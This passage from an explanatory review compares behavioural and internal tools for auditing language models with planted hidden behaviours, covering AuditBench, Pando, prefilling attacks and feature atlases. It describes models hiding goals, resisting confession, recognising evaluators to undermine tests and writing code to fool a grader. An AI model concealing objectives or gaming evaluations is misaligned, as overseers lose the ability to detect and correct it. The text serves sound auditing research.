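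Behavioural tools have done better than internal tools in most other comparisons. *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best behavioural tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the easiest models to audit, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

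Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two behavioural tools reached 15. In Cywiński and colleagues' tests, internal tools generally helped uncover secrets, but prefilling an answer with words such as "My secret is" was more effective. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings.

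Internal tools can also show what a model represents without showing what determines its answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car given ten facts about it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output, then had to predict its other decisions. When models explained their rules accurately, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Most of the internal readings depended on which fact they described and its value, and much less on whether the rule used that fact.

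Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a similar problem with behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder, did not improve these predictions over reading the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

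*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It examines the part of a model's activations that features from other models can't explain. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, and found features whose strongest examples named the planted objective, though a brand name is easier to recognise than a motive. They ranked the features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with ones that didn't, so an auditor would need to know which conversations bring it out.

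### How much could carry over

Classifiers have milder versions of most of these problems. A classifier trained mainly on benign skin lesions may lean towards "benign" whatever the image shows, and no feature corresponds to that tendency. Some units in the lesion network depended on context, switching from the lesion to a coloured patch when one was present. A classifier that decides which patients get further scans affects the data the hospital collects next. Removing one cue can also leave a classifier relying on another. Because these differences are matters of degree, methods developed for classifiers might still work on agents, though researchers would have to check more situations and follow longer sequences of actions.

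A model with a proxy goal can have two properties that are harder to find in a bird classifier. The first is a general motive, which can produce new behaviour whenever the model learns something new. The second is the ability to recognise evaluators, which undermines the tests that would normally show whether a repair had worked.

Marks is nevertheless optimistic about the approach. He thinks that if a lab had a year left before releasing a superintelligent system and was committed to reducing the risk through interpretability, it should spend that year improving SHIFT.

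Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence that a reading of this kind can identify something that affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations so that it described even numbers as penalised, converted the edit into a vector and added it to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may simply have acted like a statement in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. In their view, the experiment shows that the internal state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The effect on the choice would still be enough for someone who only wanted to change the behaviour.

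Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations than the simple behaviours they tested, but they add that failure on the simple behaviours is still not encouraging.

The test models may also have made internal tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. Across 19 models, converting internal activations directly into words revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that test models could also make the tools look better than they are. Narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so goals that develop during ordinary training could be harder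 to find than planted ones.
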